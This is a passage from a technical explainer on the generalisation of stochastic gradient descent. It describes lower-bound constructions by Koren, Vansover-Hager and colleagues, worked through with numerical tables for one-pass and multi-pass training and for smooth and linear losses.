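Suppose that nearly every field in the agency's files is blank. A field has a value with probability 1/(4n²), which is one in 400 million for n = 10,000, and every value that appears is again 0. The loss on a file is the length of the error vector over the fields that have a value:

‖z ⊙ w‖ = √(z(1)·w(1)² + … + z(d)·w(d)²).

The description w = 0 has zero loss on every file. Because values are so rare, every other description in the unit ball also has a population risk of at most 1/(2n).

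Koren and colleagues add terms to this loss that make SGD do badly on files it has already used. There are so many fields that, at every step t, some field has a value in all t − 1 earlier files. SGD lowers one such field by η. A second block of coordinates holds tiny marks that identify these fields, and a maximum over the marked fields provides the gradient, much as in the instance for GD.

The choice of field at step t depends only on earlier files, so the field is almost certainly blank in file t and all later ones. A whole pass has about n²/2 pairs made up of a lowered field and a file read at or after the step that lowers it. The probability that the field has a value in at least one of these pairs is at most about 1/8. The table shows steps 2 to 4 of a pass over four files.

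| Step | Field that SGD lowers | File 1 | File 2 | File 3 | File 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | value | blank | blank | blank |
| 3 | 12 | value | value | blank | blank |
| 4 | 20 | value | value | value | blank |

With η = ½, all three fields end at −½. The losses on the four files are then 0.87, 0.71, 0.50 and 0, so the empirical risk is 0.52, while an ERM has an empirical risk of 0.

Later steps cannot undo this, because a step changes a field only if the loss on the current file depends on it, and the field is blank in all later files. The files that penalise it come earlier in the pass, and SGD does not return to them.

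File i has values for the n − i fields that SGD lowers after step i, so its loss at the last iterate is η√(n − i). The average loss over the sample is about 0.67·η√n for the last iterate and 0.23·η√n for the average of the iterates. At the usual step size η = 1/√n, neither loss depends on n. With 10,000 files, the last iterate has an empirical risk of about 0.67 and a population risk of at most 0.00005.

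### Reducing the dimension

The proof by Koren and colleagues needs at least n^{4n} dimensions for n training examples, a number with about 160,000 digits when n = 10,000. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* reduces the dimension to order n² and makes the loss differentiable, so the result no longer depends on which subgradient SGD uses at a kink. Vansover-Hager and colleagues reduce the dimension to order n log n. For n = 10,000, these two results need roughly 300 million and 190 million dimensions. The dimension cannot fall much below n, because in lower dimensions the empirical risk is close to the population risk at every parameter.

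The smallest instance uses Feldman's function, in which each example is a random set of candidate vectors and the function penalises parameters that point towards any vector in the set. Each set contains each candidate with probability 1/(4n²). SGD stays at 0 for the first n/16 steps, while one extra coordinate records the examples. With probability at least one half, some candidate belongs to all of these first sets and to no later set, and the first sets alone determine which candidate it is. SGD moves towards this candidate for n/8 steps and stops.

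The published proof changes coordinates in blocks of 8 log n, which would make the walk 89n steps long instead of the intended n/8. Making the blocks 712 times as large corrects this error, and the rest of the calculation then works.

Using fewer dimensions gives a bound with a smaller constant. With 10,000 files, only the first 625 penalise the final parameter, and the empirical risk of the last iterate is about 0.01 above the minimum, compared with 0.67 in the larger instance. This gap also doesn't shrink as n grows if η = 1/√n, so the bound has the same order.

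### Why the training error does not explain the test error

The expected excess risk is at most the expected generalisation gap plus the expected optimisation error. On Koren and colleagues' instance, the gap is −0.67 and the optimisation error is 0.67, so they cancel. Most proofs in learning theory bound the absolute value of the gap, which here would give an upper bound of 1.33 on an excess risk that is nearly zero.

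This rules out several explanations of why one-pass SGD predicts well. Uniform convergence would make the empirical risk close to the population risk at SGD's output, and so would every form of algorithmic stability, including the weakest, which averages over samples and examples. SGD also cannot be minimising the empirical risk plus some reasonable penalty, because it does not come close to minimising the empirical risk. Koren therefore says in *Beyond Online-to-Batch*, a talk about these results, that SGD has no effective implicit bias in this setting, meaning no built-in preference for simple parameters that would explain its good predictions.

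The fresh-sample argument adds up the loss on each example just before SGD uses it. On this instance these losses are all close to zero, because file t is blank in every field that SGD has lowered so far. The loss on file t becomes large only afterwards, as SGD lowers more fields, and the argument does not cover this later loss.

Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the same loss does not solve the problem. With the standard step size 1/(λt), Koren and colleagues prove an optimisation error of order 1/(λ√n). Reducing this to 1/√n would require λ of constant order, and a penalty that strong can itself cause a constant excess risk.

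When every loss is convex, one-pass SGD cannot do much better on its training data than on new data, although it may do much worse. The smallest empirical risk is, in expectation, at most 2/√n below the best population risk, and one-pass SGD has an excess risk of at most 1/√n. Its population risk is therefore at most 3/√n above its empirical risk, or 0.03 for 10,000 files. The gap can be much larger if the losses are convex only on average. Koren and colleagues let a field count negatively in some files, so that a larger error there lowers the loss, and steer SGD towards fields that happen to have many negative entries. The population risk is then above the empirical risk by order η²n, again a constant at η = 1/√n, although SGD still predicts well.

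### One pass to record, one pass to overfit

To overfit, SGD has to reach a direction that no training example penalises but many new examples do. Vansover-Hager and colleagues use Feldman's function, where each example is a set that contains each candidate direction with probability ½, so some candidate u₀ is probably in none of the n training examples.

Vansover-Hager and colleagues, like Livni, use candidate vectors of zeros and ones, here with d = 256n entries. Each candidate has 7d/16 ones, and any two have at most 5d/16 ones in common. The loss adds a fixed offset to the parameter, so every entry starts at 5/7 of a small unit. The starting point's inner product with every candidate is therefore 7d/16 · 5/7 = 5d/16 units. Vansover-Hager and colleagues set the threshold of Feldman's function to this value, so zero is a valid subgradient for every example at the starting point.

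In the first pass, SGD stays at 0, apart from a tiny movement in one extra coordinate. This coordinate is the fingerprint from Livni's encoding argument, and by the end of the pass it identifies the whole sample. In the second pass, SGD can use it to find u₀. It lowers the entries where u₀ is 0, in blocks of 768, and then raises the entries where u₀ is 1. The gradients for these steps come from a separate loss term that is the same for all examples. The table gives the inner products in multiples of d/16 units.

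| Stage | Entries where u₀ is 1 | Entries where u₀ is 0 | Inner product with u₀ | Largest inner product with any other candidate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole first pass | 5/7 | 5/7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After the lowering steps | 5/7 | 0 | 5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| After the raising steps | 1 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

No training set contains u₀, so no training example penalises SGD or pushes it back at any stage. As the last row shows, 5/7 and the limit on how many ones two candidates share are chosen so that other candidates may reach the threshold but never exceed it.

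With 10,000 examples there are 2.56 million entries, and the lowering and raising take about 3,333 steps. SGD then stays where it is for the rest of the second pass. A new example contains u₀ with probability ½, and its loss is then η√(n/3)/8 above the threshold. The excess risk of the last iterate is therefore

η√(n/3)/16 ≈ 0.036·η√n.

At η = 1/√n this is 0.036 for every n. The slope of the loss is at most about 1.7, so the guarantee for the first pass is a little larger than it would be for slope 1. The table compares the two passes.

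| | n = 10,000, η = 0.01 | n = 1,000,000, η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee after one pass, average iterate | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| This instance after one pass | 0 | 0 |
| This instance after two passes, last iterate | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| This instance after two passes, average iterate | 0.013 | 0.013 |

For a loss with slope 1, the error after one pass over 10,000 examples is of order 0.01, and after two passes it can be of constant order. The proof gives only a small constant for the two-pass error, so the contrast is clear only for larger samples. With 10,000 examples, the average iterate after two passes still satisfies the one-pass guarantee.

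### Why the trap cannot close during the first pass

SGD could start walking towards a bad candidate earlier, for instance halfway through the first pass, by choosing one that the first 5,000 sets do not contain. But each later set in that pass is fresh and contains the candidate with probability ½, and the gradient on a set that contains it pushes SGD back. This does not happen in the second pass, because u₀ was chosen so that none of the sets contain it.

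Choosing a candidate that new sets rarely contain would avoid the corrections, but such a candidate would also add little to the risk on new data. The fresh-sample argument covers all such cases because it bounds the sum of the expected excess risks over the whole pass by 1/(2η) + ηn/2, which is 100 for 10,000 examples and η = 0.01. The expected excess risk can therefore reach ½ at no more than 200 of the 10,000 steps.

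The fingerprint at step t identifies only the examples used before that step, so Vansover-Hager and colleagues let the gradient depend only on past examples and keep it at zero until the whole sample has passed. Producing a poor fit to the training data takes less information. A candidate that the first 625 sets contain is enough, since the aim is a large loss on old examples, and new examples will almost certainly not contain it.

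### The bound for any order and any number of passes

For a constant step size and K passes, with K between 2 and n², Vansover-Hager and colleagues prove that some problem in 512n + 1 dimensions gives SGD an excess risk of at least order

min{η√T + 1/(ηT), 1}, with T = nK,

with probability at least one half. The bound holds for a new shuffle each pass, a single shuffle, and any other sequence of orders. It applies to the last iterate and to the average of any number of final iterates. From 34 passes on, the proof moves SGD along Livni's staircase instead, and the constant in front of η√T falls to about 1/24,000.

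Their upper bound for shuffled passes has the same two terms and a third, ηT/n, which exceeds η√T only when T > n², that is, after more than n passes. (A slide in Koren's talk also includes ηT/n in the lower bound, but the published theorem does not.) So for up to n passes, the worst-case rate of multi-pass SGD is known up to constants and matches that of GD with the same η and T.

A smaller step size helps only partly. The sum η√T + 1/(ηT) is smallest at η = T^{−3/4}, where it is of order T^{−1/4}. For two passes over 10,000 examples this is 0.08, so even the best constant step size gives a worst-case rate about eight times the one-pass rate of 0.01. Getting back to 0.01 takes 10,000 passes. The agency can avoid the problem by saving the average of the iterates at the end of the first pass.

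### Drawing examples at random

SGD that draws examples at random with replacement takes about 98,000 draws on average to see every example in a sample of 10,000 (the coupon collector's problem). Vansover-Hager and colleagues use the same instance, let SGD stay at 0 for the first n log n steps, and obtain the same lower bound, with probability at least ¼, from 2n log n steps on.

After n steps, this version of SGD has an excess risk of order 1/√n if its iterates are averaged with weights that fall linearly from the first to the last. At step t, the example drawn is new with probability at least 1 − (t − 1)/n. Koren and colleagues split the expected loss at each step into a part from new examples, which measures the population risk, and a part from repeated ones. The repeated examples can make the total underestimate the population risk by only order 1/√n, because the minimum of the empirical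 risk is never much lower than the best population risk. For 10,000 examples in the unit ball, their bound on the excess risk is 0.2.

The same argument applies roughly between n and n log n steps. After t steps, the next example is new with probability about e^{−t/n}, so the corrections become rarer but do not stop. The guarantee for the plain average should then worsen by a factor of about e^{T/n} and become vacuous at about ½·n·log n steps, or 46,000 for 10,000 examples. Overfitting therefore begins gradually with random draws, whereas with shuffled passes it can begin as soon as the first pass ends.

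### Smooth losses over several passes

For smooth losses, the generalisation gap after K passes is at most 2ηK, as shown by comparing two runs on samples that differ in one example. At η = 1/√n, the bound on the excess risk is then of order K/√n. The table compares the rates for n = 10,000, without constants, and its entries for smooth losses are upper bounds.

| Passes K | Kinks, η = 0.01 | Kinks, best η | Smooth, η = 0.01 | Smooth, best η |
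|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | constant | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | constant | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | constant | 0.03 | constant | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | constant | 0.01 | constant | 0.01 |

The last column requires a step size that shrinks in proportion to 1/K, which keeps the horizon ηT at √n.

The comparison of two runs works for every smoothness constant β up to 2/η, which is 200 at η = 0.01. The instance for the second pass needs a much larger β, because its kinks must be sharp enough for the gradient to change completely within a single step.

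One remedy is to round off the kinks in each example's loss before training, as in the previous section. Rounding to smoothness β lowers a loss with slope 1 by at most 1/(2β), which is 0.0025 for β = 200. For the absolute error, this replaces the V with a parabola wherever the prediction is within 0.005 of the true rent. With η = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, SGD run for two passes' worth of random draws on the rounded losses has an expected excess risk of at most about 0.05 on every convex problem. This is the sum of 0.04 for the gap, 0.0075 for the optimisation error and 0.0025 for the rounding. With the original losses, no such guarantee is possible as n grows.

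The lower bound concerns SGD on the original losses, so the rounding does not contradict it. The rounding also shows that the sample still contains enough information after the first pass. SGD overfits in the second pass because of how kinks affect its steps.

### How fast overfitting develops in the second pass

The bound of Vansover-Hager and colleagues applies from the end of the second pass onward and does not show how quickly the error grows before then. At the start of the second pass, stability bounds are vacuous and the fresh-sample argument no longer applies.

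Their instance gives a partial answer for the last iterate. With larger blocks, the lowering and raising take only s steps, after which the excess risk is η√s/16. Each step moves the parameter by at most η, so after s steps the excess risk of the last iterate is at most ηs above its value at the end of the first pass. For s = 100 and η = 0.01, η√s = 0.1 and ηs = 1, so the last iterate could deteriorate within the first 1% of the second pass.

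The average of all iterates changes more slowly, because most of the iterates come from the first pass. The first 100 steps of the second pass over 10,000 examples raise the bound on its excess risk by at most about 0.006. The order of growth between these limits is unknown for both outputs.

### Smooth losses in the unit ball

For smooth losses, nobody has shown that multiple passes must do harm when SGD stays in the unit ball. The quadratic with random signs reaches an excess risk of order ηT/n only because the parameter can leave the ball. Livni asks what sample size GD needs for smooth losses when ηT/n does not shrink, and Vansover-Hager and colleagues ask for population risk bounds for multi-pass SGD in the same setting. At η = 0.01 and n = 10,000, this setting covers runs of about 100 passes or more, where the upper bound is vacuous. Vansover-Hager and colleagues expect an answer to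 need quite different methods, because their proof depends on large gradients around the starting point.

### Linear predictors

Vansover-Hager and colleagues also ask whether SGD can overfit in the second pass where uniform convergence holds, as it does for linear predictors with bounded weights and a Lipschitz loss. The agency's original rent problem is of this type. SGD that draws examples at random cannot overfit in this setting, because the gap between empirical and population risk is of order 1/√n at every parameter in the ball. At η = 1/√n, the optimisation error of the average iterate is also at most of order 1/√n after n or more steps.

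Shuffled passes could have a larger optimisation error, since shuffling can be worse than random draws on general losses with kinks. For linear predictors, however, Koren and colleagues cite a bound of order 1/√(nK) by Shamir (2016) for K passes without replacement. This limits overfitting when the step size is suitable. Fixed orders are less safe, because sorted files can cause a large optimisation error.

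For squared errors, more than one pass can even be necessary to reach the best possible error. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) studies linear regression with d weights and noise of variance σ². For every step-size schedule in the family it covers, one pass has an error of at least order κσ²d/n for large n, where κ is the condition number. With enough passes and a suitable schedule, the error falls to about σ²d/(2n), which is the best possible, so one pass can be worse by a factor of order κ. Directions in which the loss is flat take many steps to learn, and here stopping early adds more error than overfitting does.

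*Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) similarly concludes that reusing examples can lower the test error of regression on compressed data when samples are scarce. The result assumes that the true weights and the spread of the data across directions follow power laws. The analysis covers SGD with one example per step, and extending it to classification and neural networks is an open problem.
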